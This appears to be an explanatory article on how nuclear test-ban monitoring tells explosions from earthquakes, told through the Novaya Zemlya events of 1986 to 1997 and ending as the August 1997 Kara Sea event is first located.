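# The 1997 Kara Sea seismic event and false alarms in nuclear test monitoring

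## How a nuclear test ban is monitored, and what counts as a false alarm

On 16 August 1997, a small seismic event of about magnitude 3.5 occurred under the Kara Sea, off northern Russia, about 100 km from the nuclear test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. At the end of that month, spokesmen for the US State and Defense departments said it had "explosive characteristics", which implied that Russia might have broken a test ban it had signed eleven months earlier. Most seismologists judged it an earthquake.

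### The ban and its legal standing

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids every party to set off a nuclear explosion for any purpose and sets no lower limit on size. Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. A violation can therefore be far too small for any distant instrument to detect.

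The treaty has never entered into force because all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 must ratify it first, and nine ratifications are missing. *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, lists the nine states. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia, which ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal, with 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in total as of September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Governments have also largely kept to the ban in practice. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear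 device this century, and the last of its six tests was in September 2017.

The missing ratifications matter most when a suspicious event occurs. The treaty text, published by the treaty's organisation in Vienna (CTBTO, 2023), provides for a worldwide monitoring network and for ways to follow up on its findings. A state asked by another for clarification has 48 hours to answer. Any party may request an on-site inspection, in which up to 40 people search an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres for evidence of a nuclear explosion. Neither procedure is available until the treaty enters into force. In August 1997 neither Russia nor the United States had ratified, so Washington could not invoke them. A government with doubts about an event today is in the same position and has to rely on instruments, intelligence and ordinary diplomacy.

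### Who collects the data and who decides

The International Monitoring System (IMS), unlike the inspections, already operates provisionally. It will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 were certified as of February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). To cover the places where a bomb could go off, the plan includes 170 seismic stations for waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations for sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations for very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, supported by 16 laboratories.

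Radioactive debris is the best evidence of a nuclear test. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, point out that many of the fission products the stations look for can come only from nuclear fission, and that analysts can tell a bomb's products from a reactor's. But a government that wants to test in secret will most likely test underground, because sound and fallout together would reveal an explosion in the air or the sea. Debris from an underground explosion may seep out late or not at all. Monitoring therefore depends mostly on the seismic stations, and seismic waves alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical.

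The 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, and the other 120 send data on request. Software detects signals, groups those that seem to come from one source and computes a provisional location. Analysts then check the results and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In 1997 a prototype centre (PIDC) in Arlington, Virginia, did this work with a partly built network.

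The states, not either centre, judge what an event was. The IDC routinely screens out events consistent with natural or non-nuclear causes, but under the treaty's protocol its products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event". Each government can run a national data centre to receive the IMS data and advise its ministers, and can add whatever it learns from satellites, spies or other seismometers. In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, the Columbia University seismologists Richards and Kim (1997) counted more than 10,000 seismographic stations worldwide, nearly all of them built for earthquake research.

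This division of labour spares an international secretariat from having to find its own members guilty of a violation, but it also means that nobody is responsible for clearing them. If one government calls an event suspicious, other governments can disagree and seismologists can publish their analyses, but no international body issues a finding that settles the matter.

### What a seismogram can tell

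Underground explosions and earthquakes both produce seismic waves that propagate in the same way (Ringdal, 1987), so analysts have to use the details of the record to tell them apart. Fagan, Anderson and Shumway (2008), in *Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, divide the task into three questions: where the event was, whether it was an explosion or natural, and, if it was an explosion, how large it was.

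Three types of seismic wave matter for monitoring. P (compressional) waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S (shear) waves move the rock from side to side and travel more slowly. Surface waves travel along the ground instead of through the interior and arrive last, as long, slow oscillations. The delay between P and S waves grows with distance, by roughly a second for every ten kilometres at ranges of about a thousand kilometres, so analysts can estimate an event's distance fairly well from a single station.

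To locate an event, analysts find the point that best fits the arrival times of seismic waves at several stations. They publish it with an error ellipse, an area on the map that should contain the true position with a stated probability, usually 90%. The calculation assumes a speed for the waves along each path. If those speeds are wrong, the whole ellipse shifts and may no longer contain the true position. Richards and Kim relay a warning to treat such ellipses as tentative. A sensible precaution is to recompute the location with different models of the Earth and see whether it changes.

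Many IMS stations are arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over a few kilometres or sometimes a few tens of kilometres. A wave reaches the sensors at slightly different times, and analysts use the delays to calculate its direction and apparent speed. They can also align the recordings and add them together, which strengthens the signal while random background noise partly cancels. With nine sensors, this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about a factor of three, which can reveal a weak event that would otherwise be lost in the noise.

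Seismologists call a recording regional if the station lies within about 3,000 km of the source, and teleseismic if it lies farther away. Teleseismic waves travel deep through fairly uniform rock and arrive in a relatively simple form, but weak events don't show up at such distances. Regional waves stay in the crust and upper mantle, where the rock varies a great deal from place to place, so they are more complex, and what an analyst learns about them in Nevada may not hold in the Arctic. However, they keep the high frequencies that fade on longer paths, which carry much of the information about small events.

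Seismologists measure the size of an event in more than one way. Body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the P wave, at periods of about a second or less. The National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths* gives the formula for one station as

mb = log10(A/T) + B + S

where A is the amplitude of the ground motion, T its period, B a correction for distance and depth, and S a correction for the station. The published value is the average over stations. Surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude. Comparing the two is a classic way to tell explosions from earthquakes, but it needs surface waves strong enough to measure, and in practice that limits it to events above about mb 4.0 to 4.5. The Kara Sea event fell short.

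Small events also have less certain magnitudes because fewer stations record them. Readings of the same event at different stations typically scatter by at least 0.3 magnitude units even after correction, and by a full unit or more without it. Averaging the readings from thirty stations gives a steady value, but three or four stations are too few.

Estimating an explosion's yield from its magnitude adds another uncertainty, because the same yield produces different magnitudes at different test sites. Yield is measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The National Academies' appendix quotes separate formulas for the US site in Nevada and the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan. Under these formulas, a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of mb 3.87 in Nevada and 4.45 in Kazakhstan. A magnitude of mb 4.0 would therefore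 mean a yield of about 1.4 kilotons in Nevada and about a quarter of a kiloton in Kazakhstan.

Richards and Kim estimate that magnitude 3 at Novaya Zemlya corresponds to a yield of about a twentieth of a kiloton if the explosion is well coupled, meaning packed tightly against the surrounding rock. If magnitude increases with yield at a rate similar to that at the other two sites, magnitude 3.5 would correspond to roughly a fifth of a kiloton. A tester can weaken the signal by firing the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. If this worked fully, an explosion of a few kilotons could produce a signal of only magnitude 3, but the cavity would need a volume of more than 100,000 cubic metres.

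Richards and Kim concluded from the 1997 event that monitors could cover the Russian site down to magnitude 3 and perhaps lower. The CTBTO was much more cautious in 2026, stating that the IMS can identify events consistent with a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more, ten times the yield that corresponds to magnitude 3. The two figures are closer than they look because the CTBTO was describing what the IMS can do on its own data, while Richards and Kim were considering one well-covered region and used data from stations outside the IMS.

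### False alarms, missed tests and the threshold between them

A false alarm occurs when a government treats an innocent event as a suspected violation. A missed test is the opposite error, in which monitors fail to detect a real explosion or mistake it for an earthquake. The balance between these errors depends partly on the alarm threshold, the level of suspicion at which officials ask questions, demand an inspection or make a public accusation.

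Suppose analysts give each event a single score, which is higher the more the event looks like an explosion. Earthquake scores average 0 and explosion scores average 2. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. These figures are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

| Officials act on scores above | False alarms per 1,000 earthquakes | Share of tests missed |
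|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2% |
| 1 | 159 | 16% |
| 2 | 23 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 84% |

Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also means missing more tests, because the measurements for earthquakes and explosions overlap. A better measurement would help. If a new method raised the average for explosions to 4 without changing the scatter, a threshold of 2 would still give 23 false alarms per 1,000 earthquakes, but it would miss only 2% of tests instead of half.

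Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which seismology cannot determine. A false alarm can sour relations with the accused state and make the next warning less believable. A missed test may let a country develop a weapon that others think it does not have. The table also leaves out that someone planning a secret test, unlike an earthquake, can adapt to the threshold. They would try to keep the score low, for example by decoupling, so the share of tests missed could be higher than past explosions suggest. The National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002) observes that this is difficult because an explosion can produce several kinds of signal, and all of them have to stay low.

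The table also doesn't show the base rate, which is the ratio of tests to earthquakes. In test-ban monitoring, this ratio is extremely low. In 1997 the National Academies described the main research problem as picking out possible explosions from a large background of earthquakes, quarry blasts and undersea eruptions. Tens of thousands of earthquakes at least as large as the Kara Sea event happen worldwide every year, but there have been only six known nuclear tests so far this century. With a base rate of one test per thousand earthquakes and a threshold of 2, the monitors in the example would get about 46 false alarms for every test they caught, even though the method clears almost 98% of earthquakes.

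A form of Bayes' rule puts this in one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an event was a test before anyone looks at the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a violation occurred than if it did not. In the example, a score above 2 turns up in 50% of tests and 2.3% of earthquakes, which makes the ratio about 22:

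Prior odds: 1 to 1,000.
Posterior odds: 22 to 1,000, or about 1 to 45.

The alarm has multiplied the odds of a test by 22, but the event is still almost certainly an earthquake. A record that looks more like an earthquake than an explosion has a ratio below one, which lowers the odds. Ratios from independent pieces of evidence can be multiplied together, but if the pieces share a source of error, such as a wrong assumption about wave speeds, multiplying their ratios counts the same thing twice.

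Seismologists can estimate a likelihood ratio by comparing a new event with past earthquakes and explosions. The prior probability of an explosion is harder to estimate, because a worldwide base rate is too low for an event beside an active test site, and any one site may have had too few past events to give a reliable number. Officials instead rely on intelligence about the site and their existing opinion of the government that owns it. Two governments can therefore receive the same data from Vienna and agree on every measurement, but disagree about whether to be alarmed.

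## Telling explosions from earthquakes before 1997

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. They had little data, because the United States had fired the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test called Rainier, only the year before. The experts already knew three possible discriminants, measured quantities whose values differ between explosions and earthquakes: location, depth and the direction in which the ground first moves. Seismologists added the comparison of mb with Ms in the 1960s. The ratio of P to S waves at high frequency became important in the 1980s and 1990s, when new arrays began to record small events at regional distances.

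### Location, depth and first motion

Analysts can immediately identify many earthquakes by their location. An event under deep water, far from any ship or drilling platform, is very unlikely to be a nuclear test, and hydrophones would pick up a loud signal from an explosion in the water itself. Location can't distinguish an earthquake under a test site from an explosion, and it helps little when the error ellipse covers both land and sea.

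Depth can rule out an explosion, because nobody can place a bomb very deep. Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, notes that most underground tests took place less than 1.5 km down and the deepest at about 4 km. The deepest borehole reached just over 12 km, so an event reliably located at a depth of 20 km is natural.

The best evidence of a source's depth is the echo produced when part of the P wave travels upward, reflects off the surface and follows the direct wave to distant stations. The echo arrives six or seven seconds after the direct wave if the source is 24 km deep, but an explosion at 1 km produces an echo within about half a second, which merges with the direct wave.

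Small events rarely produce a clear echo. Analysts must then infer the depth from arrival times, and distant stations constrain it poorly because a deeper event that happened slightly later would produce almost the same times. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) told users of its routine catalogue that most of its depths were accurate to about 25 km, a margin that covers everything from a test shaft to the lower crust. A depth in a bulletin may also be an assumed value. If the calculation put an event above the ground, the program reset the depth to a standard 33 km. For small shallow events recorded by few stations, analysts commonly fix the depth at zero.

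The Geneva experts put much of their hope in the direction of first motion. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first movement at every station should be a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. Each block compresses the rock ahead of it and stretches the rock behind it, so the surrounding area divides into four sectors. Stations in two of them record a push first, and stations in the other two record a pull.

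A clear pull at even one station is strong evidence against an explosion, but pushes at every station are much weaker evidence for one, because the stations may all lie in an earthquake's push sectors. This is a real risk for Novaya Zemlya, since most nearby stations are to the west. Noise also causes errors, because it often hides the first movement of a small event, and an analyst may mistake the next swing of the trace, which goes the other way, for the beginning. American underground tests in Nevada in October 1958 showed that first motions were harder to read than the experts had assumed that summer.

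A sharp onset isn't evidence of an explosion either. Sykes points out that earthquakes also produce sharp onsets at stations in the directions where their P waves are strongest.

First motion remained useful for larger events. With enough clear readings, seismologists can work out a fault-plane solution, which is the fault orientation and direction of slip that would produce the observed pattern of pushes and pulls. If slip on a fault explains the records well and the outward push of an explosion does not, the event was an earthquake.

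### Body waves against surface waves

The comparison of mb with Ms became the standard discriminant for events large enough to record around the world. A standard formula for Ms has the same form as the one for mb:

Ms = log10(A/T) + 1.66 log10(D) + 3.3

Here A is in micrometres, T is close to 20 seconds and D is the distance in degrees (one degree is about 111 km). Comparing mb with Ms compares the fast part of an event's signal with the slow part. For the same mb, an earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion.

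The National Academies illustrate the difference with two Nevada events recorded at a station in Pasadena, California. One was Kearsarge, a nuclear explosion that the United States and the Soviet Union monitored together in 1988, and the other was an earthquake near Yucca Mountain. Their local magnitudes, which here reflect the shorter-period waves, were almost equal at 5.6 and 5.7, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times as large.

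Suppose an explosion and an earthquake both have an mb of 5.0, but the explosion has an Ms of 4.0 and the earthquake an Ms of 5.0, in line with this tenfold difference. The formula then gives the size of the 20-second ground motion at a station 40 degrees (about 4,400 km) away. The table also shows a smaller explosion and earthquake, assuming for simplicity that Ms falls by as much as mb.

| Event | mb | Ms | Ground motion at 40 degrees |
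|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 5.0 | 4.0 | 220 nanometres |
| Earthquake | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2,200 nanometres |
| Explosion | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7 nanometres |
| Earthquake | 3.5 | 3.5 | 70 nanometres |

At mb 5.0, a good station can measure both the body wave and the surface wave, and an analyst can tell an explosion from an earthquake. At mb 3.5, background ground motion is likely to hide the explosion's surface wave and may hide the earthquake's too.

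The difference is partly due to the size of the source. An earthquake of mb 5 breaks a patch of fault a few kilometres across, and the rupture takes roughly a second to spread. An explosion acts on a much smaller volume of rock in a fraction of that time. This short push puts relatively little energy into long-period waves. The cavity created by the explosion also springs back after it expands, which concentrates more of the energy at shorter periods.

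The shape of the source also affects which waves it produces. A perfectly spherical explosion in uniform rock moves every particle straight outward, so it produces P waves but no S waves, which require sideways motion, and no Love waves, the surface waves that shake the ground from side to side. When its P waves reach the surface, they inefficiently generate Rayleigh waves, which roll the ground up and down and back and forth. A fault shears the rock directly and generates all of these waves strongly.

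Real explosions are not perfectly spherical. The shock can also release stress stored in the rock, which makes part of the signal look like an earthquake's. *Evidence of tectonic release in long-period S waves from underground nuclear explosions* (Lay, Wallace and colleagues, 1986) reports signs of this in the S waves from both the northern and southern test sites on Novaya Zemlya. According to the National Academies, the effect is hard to predict, especially in places with no history of testing.

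Theory therefore can't fix the dividing line between explosions and earthquakes, so seismologists have had to draw it from past examples. Selby wrote in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) that the criterion's physical basis was still not fully understood, and that North Korea's first three tests had higher Ms values than other explosions of similar mb.

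The standard formula also requires waves with a period of about 20 seconds, but small events recorded at regional distances often have their clearest surface waves at shorter periods. In *Discrimination between earthquakes and underground explosions employing an improved Ms scale* (1972), Peter Marshall and Peter Basham added corrections for the wave's period and the type of crust along its path, which let analysts calculate a usable Ms from a wider range of records.

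Frode Ringdal, who directed the Norwegian seismological centre NORSAR, applied their formula to the last Soviet test on Novaya Zemlya, on 24 October 1990. His paper *Study of low-magnitude seismic events near the Novaya Zemlya nuclear test site* (Ringdal, 1996) gives an Ms of 3.5, against an mb of 5.6. The gap of 2.1 units is far larger than for North Korea's second test. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) lists an mb of 4.51 and an Ms of 3.56 for that test. Ringdal's Ms came from a single station, so some of the difference may be measurement error. Even so, a line that separates explosions from earthquakes well at one test site may work poorly at another.

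If no surface wave is visible, analysts can still calculate how large it could have been without rising above the noise. Kværna (1997) applied the same idea to body waves in *Threshold Magnitudes*. Station readings of mb scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.4. If one station detects nothing, and its noise would have hidden a reading of up to 4.0, the event was below 4.52 with 90% confidence. If two stations with that noise level detect nothing, the limit falls to 4.20, because a larger event would have escaped detection only if both stations had read low by chance.

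An upper limit on Ms can be evidence for an explosion only if it is lower than the Ms expected from an earthquake of the same mb. A station that cannot detect a motion of 100 nanometres would miss the surface waves from both events in the table's smaller pair, so their absence from its record would not help an analyst determine which event occurred.

### P and S waves at high frequency

Below about mb 4, analysts usually have to work with regional records, for which a simple comparison of magnitudes is unreliable. However, explosions produce weak S waves for the same reason they produce weak surface waves, and at regional distances P and S waves are often visible even from a very small event. Analysts can filter a record to a narrow frequency band and divide the amplitude of the P waves by that of the S waves. A high P/S ratio suggests an explosion.

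The separation usually improves above a few cycles per second (hertz). Kitov and Rozhkov attribute this partly to the fact that P waves from earthquakes lose strength faster than those from explosions as frequency rises. They report that in earlier work on Soviet nuclear tests, chemical explosions and earthquakes, ratios of this kind performed about as well as mb against Ms, and did so for much smaller events.

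But high frequencies don't travel far. Rock absorbs a share of a wave's energy in each cycle, and a 10-hertz wave goes through ten times as many cycles per kilometre as a 1-hertz wave of the same speed. A distant station may therefore record a small event clearly at low frequencies but pick up nothing at the high frequencies an analyst needs.

The P/S ratio also depends on the path the waves take. Ringdal could not find Lg, a common regional shear wave, in the Novaya Zemlya records from northern Norway and Spitsbergen, probably because the thick sediments under the Barents Sea block it. Analysts there have to use Sn, a shear wave that travels through the uppermost mantle. Near North Korea, Kitov and Rozhkov found that Lg was clear at four stations but Sn was not visible. Because the ratio uses different shear waves in different regions, a threshold from one region can't simply be applied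 to another.

Seismologists prefer to compare a new event with known explosions and earthquakes from the same area, recorded at the same station. That was hard for events at Novaya Zemlya. The best-placed array, ARCESS in northern Norway, had recorded nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya in 1988 and 1990. Ringdal could compare the small events of the 1990s only with these two, and both were 2 to 3 magnitude units larger.

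### Why Novaya Zemlya was a hard case

An analyst who saw a new seismic signal from Novaya Zemlya had some reason to suspect a nuclear test, even though small seismic events worldwide are almost always earthquakes. Ringdal lists 42 announced underground nuclear explosions there between 1964 and 1990. He found only 15 other events, and nine of those followed enormous tests in 1973 and 1974, whose shocks had disturbed the surrounding rock. Until 1986, every signal from the area that had reached distant stations appeared to come from a nuclear test or its aftermath.

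Two other small events were probably chemical explosions. NORSAR's large array in southern Norway recorded one of magnitude 3.6 in November 1978 and one of magnitude 3.2 in August 1987. Their waveforms closely resembled those of a confirmed nuclear test of magnitude 3.8 in August 1984, and Ringdal presumed that the Soviet Union had fired conventional explosives at the site. The similarity could not show whether the two explosions were nuclear.

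The list also contains a test on 27 July 1972 that every seismic network missed. Ringdal searched NORSAR's automatic detections for that day and found nothing, so the magnitude was probably below 3.0. Russian data on the depth of the shot suggested to him that the yield was well below what was planned. The smallest Novaya Zemlya test with a known magnitude was therefore the 1984 test, at magnitude 3.8, and seismologists had no nuclear explosion of magnitude 2.5 or 3 to compare with a new event.

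Meanwhile, better instruments were detecting smaller events near the site. The global network's detection limit there was about magnitude 4.0. NORSAR lowered it to about 3.0 after 1970, and the regional arrays lowered it to about 2.5 in the 1990s. Earthquakes typically become about ten times as common with each one-unit decrease in magnitude, so lowering the limit from 4.0 to 2.5 should reveal about thirty times as many. Most would be too small for the mb and Ms comparison or for many stations to record, so better detection was bound to produce more events that nobody could identify with confidence.

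### The earthquake of 1 August 1986

The first scare came on 1 August 1986, during a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, when stations recorded an event east of the northern test site. Alan Ryall, an official at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), concluded that nobody could positively identify it. According to Sykes, Ryall's error ellipse included parts of Novaya Zemlya but not the test site. Attempts to identify the event from short-period regional records failed.

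In *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya*, the British seismologists Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall (1989) used P waves from distant stations to show that the disturbance was an earthquake. They placed the source 24 km down and found that slip on a fault explained the records, with a well-constrained fault-plane solution. The comparison of mb with Ms also supported an earthquake. They recalibrated the travel times of waves in the region and obtained a much smaller error ellipse, which lay entirely at sea.

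This evidence is strong because even a large error in the depth would leave the source deeper than any shaft, and the mechanism and the surface waves each point to an earthquake for separate reasons. But the analysis depended on clear records from distant stations, which only an event above about magnitude 4 could have produced.

The routine catalogue entry would have been a poor basis for judging whether the event was an explosion. Earthquake Track's *4.7 Magnitude Earthquake* (1986), which reproduces the USGS data, gives a magnitude of 4.7 and a depth of 10 km. The depth is uncertain by about 25 km, so it doesn't exclude an explosion. The entry also places the event about 30 km from the British study's location.

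The British team's magnitude was 4.26, more than 0.4 below the catalogue figure. Anyone who assumed the event was an explosion and used the catalogue figure would have estimated more than three times the yield implied by 4.26. Uncorrected magnitudes for small events tend to be too high because the stations that detect them are often the ones where waves arrive unusually strong. Sykes reports that for explosions in eastern Kazakhstan, NORSAR typically recorded amplitudes three times the worldwide average, and the Swedish array at Hagfors ten times. A magnitude averaged from those two stations alone would be about 0.75 units too high. The British team corrected each station's reading for its usual bias.

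### The event of 31 December 1992

On the morning of 31 December 1992, the regional arrays recorded an event of magnitude 2.7, too small for people to notice in most places. It was much closer to the test site than the 1986 earthquake. Ringdal located it less than 30 km from where most of the past explosions took place, and his error ellipse did not exclude the test site.

Some other seismologists drew smaller ellipses that did not touch the site. Ringdal doubted that anyone knew the wave speeds in the area well enough to be so precise. The Spitsbergen array, one of the most important stations for locating the event, had no recordings of known explosions there, so analysts couldn't check its travel times against a source with a known position. Regional waves also tend to build up gradually, so an analyst may pick the start of a wave later for a weak event than for a strong one. This makes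 it risky to correct a small event's location by comparing it with a large explosion.

ARPA hired several consulting firms in 1993 to study the event, and Sykes estimated that the work probably cost several million dollars. Ryall wrote in a summary of the work that the magnitude was consistent with a one-kiloton test in a cavity large enough to decouple it fully. Sykes questioned whether Russia could have carried out such a test there. The test would need a cavity about 28 metres in radius (some 92,000 cubic metres), about 1 km down in salt, and geologists know of no salt domes under Novaya Zemlya. In hard rock, radioactive gas would probably leak through cracks. Satellites should also be able to see the excavation, since there is little other mining in the area.

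The date, 31 December, also lowered the prior odds of a test. All but two of the Soviet explosions on Novaya Zemlya took place between late July and early November, and none took place between 4 December and 7 May, when the site is extremely cold and dark for much of the time. A test was still possible, because someone who wanted to hide one might choose a date when nobody expected it.

The waveforms also favoured an earthquake. At ARCESS, S waves were much stronger relative to P waves than they had been for the explosions of 1988 and 1990. The difference was visible between 4 and 8 hertz and greater between 8 and 16 hertz. Sykes took this as evidence that the event was an earthquake, and cited a similar result by Mark Fisk.

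Ringdal, who had made the ARCESS comparison, was more careful, calling it "premature to draw any firm conclusions" about the source from these ratios. Nobody knew how much the ratio normally varies among explosions or among earthquakes in this region, and it differed somewhat even between the two known explosions. It might also change with the size of an explosion, so a tiny event with a different ratio from a large explosion could still be a test. By his account, specialists generally thought the available data did not allow a confident classification.

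Ringdal's objection is sound, because two large explosions are too few to show what a small one looks like, and he had no confirmed earthquake on the same array for comparison. The ratio should still make an earthquake more likely, since it differed from theirs in the direction that physics predicts. Together with the season and the difficulty of decoupling, the ratio makes a test unlikely, but the evidence for the 1992 event is much weaker than the proof Marshall and colleagues had for the 1986 event.

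Even the magnitude depended on which frequencies were used. Ringdal measured 2.75 from waves between 2 and 4 hertz, and 3.34 from waves between 8 and 16 hertz. The signal was clearer in the higher band, but using it would have made the event seem much larger. He preferred the lower band because it is closer to the frequencies on which the worldwide mb scale is based.

### The event of 13 January 1996

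A puzzling seismic event the previous summer helps to explain the third scare. On 13 June 1995, the experimental data centre that preceded the treaty's own reported a magnitude 3.4 event about 100 km west of the islands, with a large error ellipse. Ringdal added data from Amderma, a small Russian array south of Novaya Zemlya that was not part of the treaty network, and relocated the event to the coast of the northern island, still about 200 km from the test site.

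This event was just large enough for him to look for surface waves. At ARCESS he found a signal barely above the noise and calculated an Ms of 2.4, compared with an mb of 3.5. The result fell between the values he expected for earthquakes and for explosions. He thought a reasonable screening rule would flag the event for closer study but could not identify its source. Ringdal (1998) still considered the event unclassified.

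On 13 January 1996, ARCESS and Spitsbergen recorded another event, apparently at the same place, with a magnitude of only 2.4. The data centre did not list it, presumably because it did not meet the minimum criteria for reporting. The *Washington Times* later ran two stories about a suspected Russian test. An anonymous source told the paper that Russia had carried out a low-yield test in mid-January, and one headline attributed evidence of a test to William Perry, the US defense secretary. According to Sykes, the articles implied that intelligence agencies suspected a test because activity at the test site resembled preparations for a nuclear explosion. Negotiators in Geneva were then trying to finish the treaty.

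Seismologists disagreed by as much as 100 km about where the event had occurred, which Ringdal traced to two problems. First, with only two arrays, the location depended largely on the distance from Novaya Zemlya to Spitsbergen, which analysts had to calculate from the delay between the P and S waves. Second, the distances calculated with a standard global model of wave speeds and a model calibrated for northern Europe differed by about 60 km.

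The other problem was that a P wave from a small local earthquake, probably on the mid-ocean ridge to the northwest, happened to reach Spitsbergen about five seconds before the event's S wave. An analyst who mistook it for the S wave would have underestimated the delay between the event's P and S waves by about five seconds and the distance by about 50 km. Together, the two errors could shift the event's estimated location by about 110 km.

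The array made it possible to catch the mistake. The unwanted wave crossed the sensors from the northwest at about 13 km per second, a typical apparent speed for a P wave arriving steeply from below. The true S wave came from the east at about 4 km per second. Ringdal also checked another station on Spitsbergen, about 130 km northwest of the array and so closer to the suspected local earthquake. He found both P and S waves from that earthquake in the station's data.

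With the calibrated model and the right S wave, the calculated location moved back to the coast near the 1995 event, more than 200 km from the test site. The event's P/S ratios were similar to those of the 1992 and 1995 events and lower than those of the known explosions. Ringdal again declined to name the source type. His location still undermined the suspicion in the newspapers, because it placed the event far from the test site, where the activity that had alarmed intelligence analysts took place.

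In August 1997 the *Washington Post* reported that the Clinton administration had raised the event with Moscow and later determined that an earthquake had caused it. Sykes welcomed the conclusion but wanted to know how the administration had reached it.

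## August 1997: from a weak signal to an accusation

In August 1997, as in January 1996, suspicious work at the Novaya Zemlya test site coincided with a small seismic event. This time the US government protested to Moscow within four days and commented publicly within two weeks. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reconstructed those two weeks for the *Washington Post* from interviews with officials, many of them unnamed. It is the fullest public account of what happened inside the government, but some of its sources were by then explaining a mistake.

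### Preparations on the island

In July, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, led a team of military and civilian experts on an inspection of the site, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*. According to press reports that Sykes collected, the site had been unusually busy for several months, with helicopters flying and technicians plugging test holes and stringing cables. US satellites photographed equipment being lowered into the ground and diagnostic cables running from the holes to nearby buildings. One intelligence analyst told Smith that the activity on both 14 and 16 August was "a dead ringer" for the activity around earlier Soviet tests.

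The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which runs the US national data centre and its own classified sensor network, was worried enough to send a plane with radiation detectors downwind of the site on 14 August. The plane found no trace of a nuclear explosion. This was weak evidence that no test had taken place by then, since a small underground test may leak nothing, and it was no evidence about the event on the 16th. The flight does show that AFTAC suspected a test before any seismometer had recorded a signal.

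The activity could have been preparation for a subcritical or hydrodynamic experiment, in which chemical explosives compress weapon materials without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The CTBT allows such experiments. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) points out that the preparations and safety procedures are nearly identical to those for a nuclear test, so the two would presumably look the same from a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists noted that past tests and subcritical experiments used much of the same equipment. The United States had carried out a subcritical experiment in Nevada that July.

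US analysts also had a recent precedent. The Jamestown Foundation reports that, after the scare over the January 1996 event, a Russian atomic energy ministry official admitted that Russia had conducted a hydrodynamic experiment on Novaya Zemlya early that year. *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (Richelson, 2006) includes a declassified intelligence bulletin of 5 January 1996 that discussed how ambiguous activity at test sites might become under a test ban, so the agencies knew about the problem well before they misjudged the August 1997 event.

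### The first location

The event occurred at 02:11 GMT on Saturday 16 August. A station at Norilsk in northern Siberia recorded it first. Russia's defence ministry operated the station, which sent its data automatically to the prototype data centre in Arlington. Data from Norway, Finland and Sweden followed within minutes.

ARCESS, the array in northern Norway best placed to observe Novaya Zemlya, recorded nothing because it was under repair after a power surge. Analysts therefore had one fewer station for locating the event, and they lost their best chance to compare the new signal with those from the 1988 and 1990 tests on the same instruments.

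About an hour after the event, software at the data centre calculated a location in the Kara Sea. NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997) gives the automatic coordinates as 72.79° N, 57.37° E. The centre's analysts then checked the signals by hand and moved the location by only about 16 km, to another point at sea.

The sources differ on how many stations contributed to the first estimate. Smith writes that the centre had signals from five stations, while van der Vink and colleagues count three after one hour, four after four hours, five after ten and six in the final solution. The lower count fits better with the Norwegian report, which states that only three primary stations detected the event and that the system had to retrieve data from Spitsbergen, an auxiliary station, afterwards.

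More importantly, the sources disagree about what the first analysis showed. NORSAR writes that the analysis "indicated that this event could have taken place on land" and that the signals resembled those of an explosion. According to Smith, officials at the centre placed the event at sea from the start, and the first computer solution ruled out the test site. Richards and Kim also describe an automatic location close to the final one, and say that error ellipses calculated with different Earth models all lay in the Kara Sea.

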